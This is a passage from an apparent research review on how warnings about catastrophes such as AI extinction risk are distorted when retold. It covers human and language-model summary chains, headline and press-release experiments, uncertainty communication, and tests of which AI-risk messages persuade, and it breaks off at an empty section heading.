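Concern rose by 23 points out of 100 in the calm group but only 11 in the stressed group. The equation's influence factor was 0.43 for the calm group, close to the original estimate, and 0.23 for the stressed group. The stressed group's messages were also less negative, with 37% negative statements compared with 43%. However, the body's stress reaction seems to differ from the feeling of stress, because people who said they felt stressed when they answered were more concerned about triclosan. The speech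 also had nothing to do with triclosan, and Popovic and colleagues point out that a danger that itself causes the stress, such as an epidemic, might make people more attentive to bad news.

Each participant wrote only one message, so the experiment tested a single link, not a chain. Of the statements that took a side, 77% were negative in the calm group's messages and 73% in the stressed group's, both slightly lower than in the articles. As a share of all statements, negative ones were more common in the calm group's messages than in the articles, mainly because the writers left out neutral material. If the first link in the original chains was similar, the shift towards alarm must have happened at later links.

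### A second look at the source

In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave the first person in each of 14 chains a balanced text of about 1,500 words, with 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Seven chains were about nuclear energy and seven about food additives, and the 154 participants wrote to each other online. The researchers chose nuclear energy as an example of a dread risk, a hazard that people see as uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and catastrophic. Human extinction fits that description at least as well.

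In the nuclear messages, 74% of the statements that took a side were negative, compared with 65% in the messages about food additives. The nuclear messages became more negative along the chain, while any trend in the food messages was too small to distinguish from chance. Jagiello and Hills conclude that dread makes a message turn negative faster. But a direct test found no significant difference between the two trends, so their data support only the weaker claim that the nuclear messages were more negative overall. Participants' own sense of danger also rose about equally for both topics.

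The number of participants overstates the size of the experiment. Messages in the same chain depend on one another, so the comparison between topics rests on seven chains of each kind, although the researchers' test treated all 154 messages as independent. Nuclear energy also differs from food additives in more than how much dread it causes. For example, most people have heard of Chernobyl and may have started with a story to tell.

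After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches. The sixth person on one branch read only the fifth person's message, while the sixth person on the other also read the original articles.

| Sixth person in the chain | Message only | Message and articles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a statement was distorted | 61% | 20% |
| Chance that a new statement appeared | 41% | 78% |
| Nuclear chains: more negative than the first person's message? | Yes | Yes |

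The articles corrected the facts but did not restore the balance, because a message can be one-sided even when every statement in it is true. The nuclear articles said that more than 100,000 people had to move after Chernobyl and that nuclear plants produce no greenhouse gases. A message that repeated the first statement and left out the second would be accurate but give a different impression from the articles.

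The experiment had only seven nuclear chains, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from rereading the source articles. But the informed sixth person still wrote a more negative message than the first person, who had read the same articles, probably because the sixth had also read a short message from a stranger. A link to the original report may therefore help readers get the details right but do little to counter the slant of whatever they read alongside it. The experiment didn't test telling the sixth person which side of the story was missing, which might have worked better.

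People who said they knew more about the topic wrote less negative messages and changed their minds less. The effect on messages was clear for food additives but not statistically significant for nuclear energy.

The researchers had selected the articles for their balance, but a balanced article may not reflect how dangerous nuclear power is. The drift therefore made the retellings less faithful to the articles, but not necessarily less accurate about the danger.

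### When reassurance wins

Shirado, Crawford and Christakis (2020), in *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, found that good news spread faster than bad news. They had 2,480 people play an online game in 108 networks of 10 to 60 players. Each player began with $2 and could pay $1 at any time to evacuate. The game ended after 75 seconds, and in half the sessions it ended with a disaster in which the players who had stayed lost all their money.

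One player in each network knew in advance whether the disaster would strike. The four players connected to that person knew who it was, and the rest knew only that someone had this information. Players could press a "Safe" or "Danger" button, which turned their symbol blue or red for five seconds on the screens of the four people connected to them. Everyone who escaped the disaster, or stayed when there wasn't one, earned ten cents for every other player who had made the right choice, so players had a reason to be truthful.

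The networks helped when no disaster was coming, because fewer people paid for an unnecessary evacuation. But when a disaster was coming, no type of network did better than people who played alone, and most did worse. Of the 152 solo players without inside information, 43% evacuated. Within ten seconds, about 40% of players in 20-player networks facing a disaster were signalling that all was well, and most of those signals were false.

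Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, but true signals spread no faster than false ones. Each safe signal a player saw reduced the rate at which they warned others or evacuated by about 40%. A danger signal had a stronger effect in the other direction, so bad news was more persuasive in this game too, but too few players sent danger signals to outweigh the safe ones.

The researchers also ran the game in classrooms and asked players afterwards to explain their choices. Some who had received no information took that to mean they were safe, and told their neighbours so. Others knew they were next to the informed player but still didn't pass on the warning. Because a signal lasted only five seconds, players often sent it again after a pause, and the informed player's neighbours took the repetition as a sign of doubt.

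Because of these mistakes, the average player in a 20-player network with a disaster coming earned $0.47. Each player could have earned $2.90 if the warning had reached everyone and they had all acted on it.

In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, Shirado (2022) then let 2,786 new participants play four rounds. When a disaster was coming, only about 20% of players in networks evacuated in the first round, compared with 23% of people playing alone, so this time the networks didn't help but didn't clearly do harm either. This makes the earlier finding that talking to others suppresses necessary evacuation less secure than the finding that reassurance spreads first.

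With experience, players became more likely to evacuate when a disaster was coming. By the fourth round, the evacuation rate had risen by 22 percentage points among solo players, by 33 in fixed networks, and by 47 in networks where players could change whom they followed between rounds. False reassurance still spread at first, but true warnings now spread soon after. Players had learned to follow people who had been right before, so the informed player gained followers.

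The improvement was smaller when a different player had the information each time, because players could no longer use past accuracy to tell whom to listen to. Shirado also copied the networks that experienced players had built and put newcomers in them, with the informed player in the same central position. These newcomers had never seen a warning come true, and they did no better than other first-time players when a disaster was coming.

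People who hear a warning of human extinction are in a similar position to players in the first round of the game. Nobody can learn from the event itself, and the source can't build a record by predicting it correctly several times. A source could still earn trust by being right about smaller dangers, though the game didn't test whether that trust would carry over to a warning of extinction.

### Why alarm grows in one setting and reassurance in the other

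Cost is an obvious explanation. People could pass on or believe the warning about triclosan without giving anything up, whereas a player who believed a warning had to give up half their money. Shirado and colleagues think this cost is partly why people didn't want to listen. But when they made evacuation cheaper in an extra experiment, players in networks still stayed put. Either even a small cost discourages people, or cost isn't the main reason. The most direct test would be a triclosan chain in which believing the message costs money, but nobody has run one.

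People's starting assumptions may matter more. In the original triclosan experiment, participants' initial worry about chemicals averaged 0.65 out of 1, and the articles were mostly negative. In the evacuation game, most players had no information and seem to have assumed that nothing would happen. If so, both groups moved towards what their members already believed, much as the theory of iterated learning predicts. But Popovic and colleagues asked about triclosan by name and found an average initial concern of only 30 out of 100, which fits this explanation less well.

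Another difference is that people in the triclosan chains could say whatever they liked, while players in the game had only two signals. The players couldn't pass on the kind of detail that separates a reliable warning from a rumour, such as "the person next to me has been told".

On the other hand, players could keep quiet, while participants in the chains had to pass the message on. Most people who hear a warning probably never repeat it, and those who do will choose the version they find most worth repeating. When every participant must retell the message to exactly one other person, a dull version travels as far as an exciting one. The chains therefore measure how accurately people retell a warning, but provide almost no evidence of how widely it would spread. Each participant also has to rely on one stranger's account, whereas someone who hears a frightening claim at work can look it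 up at home.

When people pass on a warning about AI, alarm may grow while they are only talking, but reassurance may take over when heeding the warning would mean giving something up, such as a useful product or a lead over a rival country. This is a long extrapolation from conversations about an antibacterial agent and a game played for two dollars.

### Shortening and retelling

People usually shorten a message when they pass it on, so it's hard to tell whether the shortening or the retelling distorts it. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) separated the two effects in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*. They used 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long, on subjects such as vaccination and breast cancer. One worker cut an abstract to 1,000 characters, another cut that summary to 500, and others continued to 250, 125 and 64.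 For comparison, separate workers wrote summaries of the same lengths directly from the abstract.

Summaries in the chains stated the paper's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than summaries of the same length written from the original. Brevity therefore can't explain the difference, and neither can forgetting, since every worker had the text they were summarising on the screen. A short warning written by someone who has read the report should be more reliable than an equally short one based on an article about a press release about the report.

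The conclusion was preserved less well than any other part. This is consistent with the triclosan chains, where the verdict lasted best, because a conclusion contains more than a verdict. One of the papers concluded that, among non-smokers, people who drank more coffee had lower death rates. "Coffee is good for you" keeps the verdict but drops the non-smokers and turns a correlation into a cause. The core content of a warning about catastrophe resembles the full conclusion, since it includes a condition and a remedy as well as the message that something is bad. The survival of alarm in a chain is therefore poor evidence that the warning has survived.

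In some chains, the summaries in the middle were good, and the final message was less distorted than one written directly from the abstract, probably because someone had already picked out the essentials. Summaries that kept the original's key phrases were also less likely to change its meaning than those that paraphrased it. Anyone issuing a warning could use both findings by publishing their own short version, in words that others can copy.

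Feelings can survive retelling without growing stronger. In *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game*, Breithaupt, Li and colleagues (2018) had people retell stories that ranged from unsurprising to very surprising. The retellers accurately preserved the level of surprise, even when the facts behind it changed. If the same is true of worry, a mildly worrying story should stay mildly worrying. However, the study used stories rather than warnings, and nobody had to decide whether a real product was safe.

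### Chains of language models

Many people now read summaries written by language models, sometimes of texts that another model has already condensed. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through 100-step chains of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step, the model received only the previous version and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They ran each chain 100 times.

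The experiment began with an invented 195-word news story about a city renovating its libraries, and tracked 26 details. After 100 steps, the story was about 50 words long and contained an average of 8.8 of the details. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but hedges had a half-life of one step. The story had only two hedges, one of them a councilman's remark that the budget was "likely to increase", so this is thin evidence about hedges in general. Hardly any text goes through 100 models, but these early losses suggest that the damage can happen in a chain of realistic length.

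Ghafouri and Ferrara tested certainty more thoroughly, using ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners and weight that ranged from extremely tentative to absolutely certain. On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended close to 4.4, because the model made the cautious ones more confident and toned down the exaggerated ones. A careful warning and a hysterical one would come out sounding much alike, so a reader could no longer tell from the tone how sure each source had been.

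The model also left out some of the disagreement. A text about data privacy started with three points of view and had an average of 0.9 of them left at the end. All the chains began with a statement that every option involves trade-offs, and 59% still had one at the end.

To test emotions, the researchers used social media posts about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each written to express a different feeling. After the hundredth step, they asked the model to pass the post on to a human reader. The table shows how often another AI judge still recognised the original emotion.

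| Original emotion | After 100 steps | After the rewrite for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anxiety lasted through 100 handovers between machines but then mostly disappeared when the model wrote for a person. Hope was the main emotion in 55% of the final versions of the anxious post. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that the model's training to be helpful makes it encouraging. Encouragement may suit someone nervous about a new job, and the model might treat a pandemic warning differently. If it doesn't, machine summaries will tend to remove the alarm that human chains preserve.

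People and machines also seem to lose facts in different ways. The people in the triclosan chain replaced some of what they had forgotten with new material, while the model mostly just left things out. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* also found more invention by people, and suggests this is because they remember the experience of hearing a story as well as its words. A model summarizing a warning may therefore be more likely to leave out the condition that made it true than to add a false claim.

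All these chains used one model and nearly the same instruction, and "share the important parts" is close to an instruction to cut. A different model, or a request to keep every caveat, could give different results. Ghafouri and Ferrara also showed either the original texts or the final versions to human readers, about 200 for each type of text. Readers found the machine versions more polished and credible but less balanced, and they remembered the facts less accurately.

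## Experiments on whether accuracy costs a message its audience

People in a transmission chain have to hear the whole message, but visitors to a news site can skip it, so communicators often fear that a careful warning will lose readers before they learn anything. They assume that accurate messages use harder words, sound less alarming and carry caveats, but a writer can change any one of these without changing the others. For example, "AI could kill everyone" is simple and alarming but still hedged by the word "could". Researchers have tested wording, tone and caveats separately, with different results.

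### Simple wording

News sites often test several headlines for the same story by showing each to a random group of visitors and counting clicks. Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, analysed 7,371 of these tests from the *Washington Post*, with nearly 20,000 headlines, and 22,664 from Upworthy, a site that became famous for clickbait about uplifting stories. They scored each headline's simplicity by how common its words were, how easy its words and sentences were to read, how informal its style was, and how few characters it had.

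They then compared the simplest and most complex headlines in each test to see whether a bigger gap in simplicity went with a bigger gap in clicks. It did, but the correlation was only 0.055 at the *Post* and 0.022 at Upworthy, so simplicity accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in the click gaps at the *Post* and 0.05% at Upworthy. Shulman and colleagues point out that small effects add up on a site with 70 million visitors a month. If each visitor reads three stories, a rise in the click rate from 2.0% to 2.1% means over 200,000 extra readers. The arithmetic is right, but the rise is hypothetical and they did not measure it.

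The tests probably understate the effect of plain language. Professional editors wrote all these headlines for a general audience, so none was as technical as the abstract of a research paper. Replacing jargon with ordinary English may matter much more than making a newspaper headline slightly simpler.

Length was the only one of the four ingredients of simplicity that didn't work as expected. Shorter headlines did no better at the *Post*, and longer ones got more clicks at Upworthy. This doesn't refute Arnold's five-word limit, which was about what a large group can remember and act on together, but a headline doesn't need to be that short to get people to click.

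Other researchers had expected the opposite, that harder-to-read headlines would win, partly because earlier work had found that successful novels were less readable. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (2023) tested this in a separate study of Upworthy.

Shulman and colleagues showed ten headlines to 524 people recruited online and asked which story they would read. Half the participants saw simple versions of some headlines and the other half saw complex versions, while the remaining headlines were the same for everyone. Among those shown the simple versions, 69% chose one of them over the unchanged headlines, compared with 44% of those shown the complex versions. Participants then saw three-word phrases and said whether each had appeared in the headlines. Those who had seen the simple versions scored about half a standard deviation higher. This suggests that people skimmed past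 the complex headlines, although recognising a phrase is not the same as understanding it.

The researchers gave the same tasks to 249 professional writers, about half of them current or former journalists. The writers showed no preference for simple headlines. They remembered phrases from simple and complex headlines equally well, and remembered more than the public did. When they guessed which of two *Post* headlines had won more clicks, they got about three out of six right, the score expected by chance.

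Shulman and colleagues conclude that people who write the news read it differently from people who only consume it. That is plausible, although these writers had signed up for a webinar on effective writing and may have tried harder than people doing an online task for two dollars. The guessing result counts less against the journalists than it seems to, because simplicity explains so little of the difference in clicks that always picking the simpler headline would probably have worked only slightly better. Experts should still test sentences they think are clear on someone else.

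*Communicating Risk in the Age of Misinformation*, a 2026 review, describes research in which simplified, AI-written summaries of scientific papers were easier to understand and more credible, but sometimes made the scientists seem less expert.

### Negative tone

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues used the Upworthy tests to find out whether bad news attracts readers (*Negativity drives online news consumption*, 2023). They began with 22,743 tests and kept the 12,448 that compared at least two different headlines. All the headlines in a test led to the same story, so any difference in clicks came from how Upworthy presented it.

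The researchers counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%, in relative terms. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would bring it to about 1.42%, or about three extra clicks for every 10,000 people who saw the headline. A typical difference in length between headlines changed the odds of a click by about 4%, compared with 1.5% for a typical difference in the share of negative words.

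Counting words is a crude way to measure tone. One chatty headline about cannabis counted as negative because it contained a swear word, and it got more clicks than three politer versions. But the result held with two other dictionaries, and negative words drew more clicks even though Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news.

Robertson and colleagues predicted that words associated with fear would raise clicks on Upworthy headlines, but found that they lowered them. A typical increase in fear words cut the odds of a click by 0.7%, while the same increase in sadness words raised them by 0.7%. Anger words had no clear effect. So although negative headlines get more clicks in general, frightening headlines about catastrophe may not. The researchers suggest that fear may matter more when people decide what to share in public than when they choose what to read in private. Upworthy's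 readers may also have come to the site to feel better, in which case a newspaper's readers could respond differently.

A negative message can still be accurate. A truthful warning about extinction is already about as negative as a message can be, so exaggerating the odds would not make it more so.

A scientist using the Upworthy archive later noticed that some headlines had reached suspiciously different numbers of people, according to Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive. The likely cause was a cache, which stores ready-made copies of web pages. For about six months from June 2013, it seems to have shown every visitor the same headline for a while before switching to the next, instead of choosing one at random for each person. The problem may affect 22% of the tests. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results. Shulman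 and colleagues' Upworthy figures include the faulty months, so their *Post* figures are safer to rely on.

### Caveats in press releases

Many warnings reach the public through journalists, who may ignore a press release that sounds too careful. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 312 press releases about health research from nine British press offices. The researchers suggested randomly chosen changes just before publication.

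For some press releases, the researchers suggested matching the main claim to the evidence. If a study had only observed that wine drinkers get more cancer, the release should say that wine "may" increase the risk, but if an experiment had shown that wine increases the risk, the release could say so. For other releases, they suggested adding a statement about what the study could show, such as a sentence explaining that an observational study can't prove that wine caused the cancer. A third group got both suggestions, and a control group got only a harmless synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press officers could accept or refuse any suggestion. The researchers then collected 2,257 resulting news stories.

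Journalists covered 55% of the releases both in the groups with suggestions about the main claim and in the groups without. For the explicit statements, they covered 53% with a suggestion and 56% without, a difference small enough to be chance. This agrees with earlier observational findings that exaggerated releases won no extra coverage. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) set out to check those findings in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*.

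The randomised comparison is weaker than it sounds because the press offices had become more careful on their own. By publication, about 91% of main claims matched the evidence in the groups with suggestions, but so did 82% in the groups without. The explicit statements differed more, appearing in 40% of releases with a suggestion and 17% of the rest. Adams and colleagues were therefore mostly comparing cautious releases with other cautious releases. Even if the comparison is taken at face value, the margin of error for the main claims is consistent with coverage falling from 55% to roughly 46% or rising to about 61%.

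They also compared the releases by what they actually contained, and found that journalists covered 66% of those with an explicit statement and 52% of those without one. This comparison wasn't randomised, and the offices that added caveats may have had more newsworthy studies. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that caution greatly reduces coverage, and the trial as a whole gives communicators more reason to include caveats than to leave them out.

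Journalists dropped most of the caveats in press releases and almost never added their own. When a press release explained the limits of its evidence, only 20% of the resulting stories did too, compared with under 1% when it didn't.

News stories were more likely to keep caution that was part of the main claim. For observational studies, 56% of news headlines were suitably cautious when the press release's headline was, compared with 23% when it wasn't. This comparison isn't randomised either, but it suggests that a condition is more likely to be kept if it is part of the main claim ("if AI automates its own research, people could lose control") than if it comes in a separate sentence near the end.

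Making a press release more accurate sometimes meant strengthening its language. The researchers left plain causal claims alone when an experiment supported them, and suggested such claims when a release was too cautious. If a scientist adds "may" to every claim, readers can't tell a guess from a well-tested result.

### Saying how uncertain a number is

A range is another kind of caveat, and it takes up very little space. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested ranges in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

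In the first experiment, people read a short text containing a figure, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. One group saw only the figure. Another also read that the true number could be between 1,413,000 and 1,555,000. A third read instead that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be "somewhat higher or lower". Trust in the figure averaged 4.52 out of 7 in the first group, 4.31 in the second and 3.51 in the third.

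Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people who produced the number hardly changed with a range (a fall of 0.03) and fell slightly with the vague sentence (0.21). Readers had some reason to react more strongly to the vague sentence, because "somewhat higher or lower" left them to guess how wrong the figure might be, which a range would have shown.

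Single-word hedges had almost no effect. Readers who saw "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000" trusted the figure as much as readers who saw no hedge, and thought it just as certain. They seem not to have noticed the hedge. If so, a writer who relies on "estimated" to convey serious doubt will keep readers' trust but leave them unaware of the doubt.

Readers also didn't see the figure as significantly more or less certain when the researchers halved or doubled the width of the range. This is a problem for warnings about existential risk, where experts' estimates can differ a hundredfold. A reader might conclude from both "between 2% and 8%" and "between 0.1% and 50%" only that nobody knows the exact figure.

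In the BBC experiment, some readers of a real article about unemployment saw the rate given as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They thought the figure slightly less certain than other readers did, but trusted it about as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) describes a later experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 participants. It found that giving a range might slightly lower trust in the number but had no effect on trust in its source.

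These results are encouraging for statisticians, and they held even when the range was wide. One text gave a fall in unemployment of 116,000 with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, and readers trusted it about as much as the figure alone. But all these numbers describe the present or the recent past, and someone with enough time and money could in principle check them. Van der Bles and colleagues separate this kind of uncertainty from uncertainty about the future. Nobody can measure the probability that civilisation will end this century in the same way, and a range of expert estimates may reflect disagreement among experts more than the limits of a sample, so people may well react differently to it.

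### Candour about drawbacks

A communicator can also admit points against the recommendation. Someone warning about AI, for example, might say that the proposed regulation would delay useful products, or that the danger may never arrive.

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, rewrote persuasive official texts to give both sides, state the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and correct likely misunderstandings. In April 2021, they gave each of 1,959 unvaccinated British adults one of two texts about COVID-19 vaccines. The persuasive text called the vaccines safe and effective and urged people to get one. The balanced text, which was nearly twice as long, reported how many people had caught COVID-19 in a typical trial, how common the side effects were, and that nobody yet knew how long protection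 would last. The two groups had about the same trust in what they read and were equally willing to be vaccinated.

The second experiment, with 1,034 people, used texts about building a nuclear power station. This time the balanced text was about as long as the persuasive one. Its readers trusted it slightly more (by 0.17 standard deviations) but were less supportive of building the plant. Every group read a text, so it is unclear whether the persuasive version raised support, the balanced version lowered it, or both.

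Trust also varied with readers' starting views, which the average figures don't show. In both experiments, people who started out sceptical trusted the balanced text more than the persuasive one, while people already in favour trusted the two about equally. The most enthusiastic seventh of the vaccine sample trusted the persuasive text slightly more. A campaign that tests its material on its own supporters could therefore misjudge what works on everyone else.

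In 2021, the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues found a sharper conflict between trust and agreement. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes their experiments, which they planned and registered in advance, on more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. Openness about a COVID-19 vaccine's negative features made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance was no better at persuading people to take the vaccine, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

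More recent trials also find that being open about weak or uncertain evidence can weaken a recommendation. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* (2025) reports experiments in Norway and the United States that tested messages about whether wearing glasses protects people from COVID-19. Participants who read that the evidence was uncertain, or who saw a margin of error, were less likely to say they would wear glasses. A margin of error combined with plain language lowered trust in Norway, but the fall in the United States was smaller and could have been due to chance. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception* reports two 2021 trials on the same advice. People who read that the evidence was of low quality trusted the advice less, and were less inclined to follow it, than people who read that the evidence was of high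 quality.

People who learn that a measure may not work have good reason to put less effort into it. A communicator who wants them to decide for themselves should count that as a success, though one who wants a law passed will see it as a drawback.

The argument for being accurate even if it loses some of the audience depends on what happens later. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) had 328 British adults read a government representative's announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. Half read a confident version and half an uncertain one, and everyone then read information that conflicted with it. Those who had read the confident version lost more of their willingness to be vaccinated (by 0.34 standard deviations) and more of their trust in the government. A single experiment of this size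 can't settle much, and the contradiction came within minutes instead of years. But most of the other studies measured trust only once, straight after people had read the message, before an overconfident source could be shown to be wrong.

This matters more when a warning gives a date. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025) discusses the further precaution of explaining that tentative findings are a normal part of science, perhaps through someone other than the source. Evidence that this protects credibility is still limited.

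Trust on its own may not get people to act. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* (2025) pools experiments with 3,761 people in which researchers raised trust in science. The increase had no detectable effect on whether people intended to keep their distance, wash their hands, wear masks or get vaccinated. A candid source that loses some agreement today therefore can't rely on trust to regain it. Candour more plausibly reduces the loss when the news changes.

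### Methods for keeping the core

If people will forget most of a warning, its author can still try to influence what they remember. According to fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, people store a message's exact wording and its gist separately, and they base decisions mostly on the simplest gist that distinguishes the options.

People can choose differently between the same two options depending on whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths. In a well-known puzzle, a disease will kill 600 people unless somebody acts. One programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain programme. But when the same programmes are described in terms of deaths, so that 400 people die under the first and the second has a one-third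 chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do, most people choose the gamble.

According to the theory, people reduce the first version to "some are saved" against "some are saved, or none are", and prefer the sure option. They reduce the second version to "some die" against "some die, or nobody does", and prefer the gamble. Reyna and Brainerd tested this by leaving out the part of the gamble that mentions nobody being saved, or nobody dying. Participants could still work out the missing part, so they lost no information, but the difference between the two versions largely disappeared. When the researchers left out the other part instead, the difference grew.

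On this account, a listener may reduce both a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction to "it could happen". Moving a listener from "it can't happen" to "it could" would then matter far more than moving them from 5% to 10%. This fits the finding that readers notice a range but not its width. It also means that a communicator who gives only a number leaves the listener to choose the gist.

In 2014, Reyna and Britain Mills reported a trial of the idea with 734 American teenagers. Some took a standard course on avoiding pregnancy and infection, some took a version rewritten to emphasize the gist of each lesson, and a control group took neither. Compared with the control group, the gist version improved 17 of 26 outcomes and the standard course improved 12. The outcomes were mainly attitudes, intentions and what the teenagers said they had done, so the trial did not test how well people understood a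 particular message or could retell it. A course can also repeat its point over hours, unlike a news story.

**Fact boxes** are small tables that show what happens to people who do and don't take a treatment, usually as numbers out of a hundred or a thousand. The physicians Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch tested them in 2009 as a replacement for the small print in American drug advertisements. Of the people who saw a box about a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, 72% could state its benefit correctly, compared with 9% of those who saw the small print.

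Most of that gap probably came from giving people numbers that the advertisements had left out or buried. In 2020, the psychologist Cameron Brick and colleagues ran a fairer test of the format with 2,305 British adults, who read the same information either in a box or as ordinary text. The box improved comprehension by 0.39 standard deviations, and six weeks later its readers still remembered slightly more, by 0.12 standard deviations. Neither trial had participants retell what they had read. The six parts of a full warning would fit in a box of this kind, though for many existential risks the row for likelihood would have to contain a disputed guess or be left blank.

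**Putting a number next to its verbal label** helps readers interpret the label as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%. In 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues reported a test of how well people in 24 countries understood sentences containing such phrases. Readers generally took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, but came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence also gave the numerical range.

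Van der Bles and colleagues tried a related combination, "an estimated 116,000 (±99,000)". Readers noticed the uncertainty and trusted the figure somewhat less than one with no hedge. The questions measured how certain and trustworthy the number seemed, not whether readers understood it or how they would retell it.

A verbal label for a probability needs care when the danger is extreme. "Unlikely (about 5%)" is a fair description of a 5% chance, but if fuzzy-trace theory is right, many people will remember only "unlikely". When the danger is human extinction, that leaves them with the impression that they can stop thinking about it. "A one in twenty chance of losing everyone" gives the same probability, and its gist is much closer to what the person giving the warning meant.

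**Asking people to say the message back** is common in medicine, where it is known as teach-back. A doctor asks the patient to explain the plan in their own words, corrects any mistakes, and asks again. In 2010, the surgeon Aaron Fink and colleagues reported a trial with 575 patients at American veterans' hospitals who were about to consent to an operation. Those who had to repeat the key points scored about 71% on a comprehension test, compared with 68% for the others, which is a small gain for the extra time it takes. The researchers did not score the retelling itself, and the listener was a doctor who already knew the right answer.

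These trials give some evidence of what the first person understands, but almost none of what the second person hears from them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues came closer with their summary chains, which showed that a retelling changes less when it reuses the original's key phrases. Before a warning goes out, its author can ask ten people to repeat it, and rewrite the sentence if most of them leave out its condition.

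## Experiments on which messages about catastrophe persuade

People can understand a warning, remember it and repeat it correctly without acting on it. Anyone who wants the public to act on AI therefore has to decide whether to talk about extinction or about something that affects people more directly.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend messages about jobs and children. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI and asked which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages were divided equally among six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. A typical participant saw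 each message three or four times.

Jobs did best, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and their paper openly argues for mobilising the public. They believe AI could cause human extinction, so they had no obvious motive to make extinction messages look weak. But they had a strategy to defend and chose the messages themselves, which could have biased the results.

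### What a forced choice measures

The test measured how compelling people found each message relative to the others. Under the simplest scoring method, a message gains a point when someone picks it as the most compelling and loses a point when someone picks it as the least. Each question adds one point and subtracts one, so the scores must average zero, and some theme has to come last even if all 18 messages are persuasive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jobs message would get 12% of people to sign a petition and an extinction message would get 11%. If everyone slightly preferred the jobs message, the ranking would be the same as if the extinction message got no one to sign.

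The researchers also didn't check whether anyone understood a message, believed it, or later contacted a representative. Their focus groups give some reason for doubt, because participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One of the mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it lowered the score for the whole theme, while the other two together scored about zero. A different set of extinction messages might have done better, although they would have needed to do much better to beat the messages about jobs.

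Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the result. One is that people avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs, so they dismiss the message. But death alone doesn't seem to put people off. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill people, did better than messages about extinction. The researchers also describe strong public interest in teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and focus groups kept bringing up these deaths.

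Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI that improves itself faster and faster sounds unrealistic. The test can't show whether this matters, because it didn't measure how well participants understood growth. A message can warn of extinction without mentioning growth.

The last explanation, that people engage most with information about their own lives, fits the results best. But the strongest response to the messages about jobs and children came from older people, particularly those over 65 with adult children. Most people in that group have presumably retired. People without children ranked the children theme second. "Their own lives" therefore has to include their families and perhaps anyone they can easily picture. A simpler possibility is that people respond to dangers they already believe in. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that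 they have no direct evidence that any of these mechanisms explains how people react to warnings about AI.

They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which they credit with changing opinion about nuclear war. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that a message about mass death can move people who have seen something like it happen.

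### Extinction messages that changed minds

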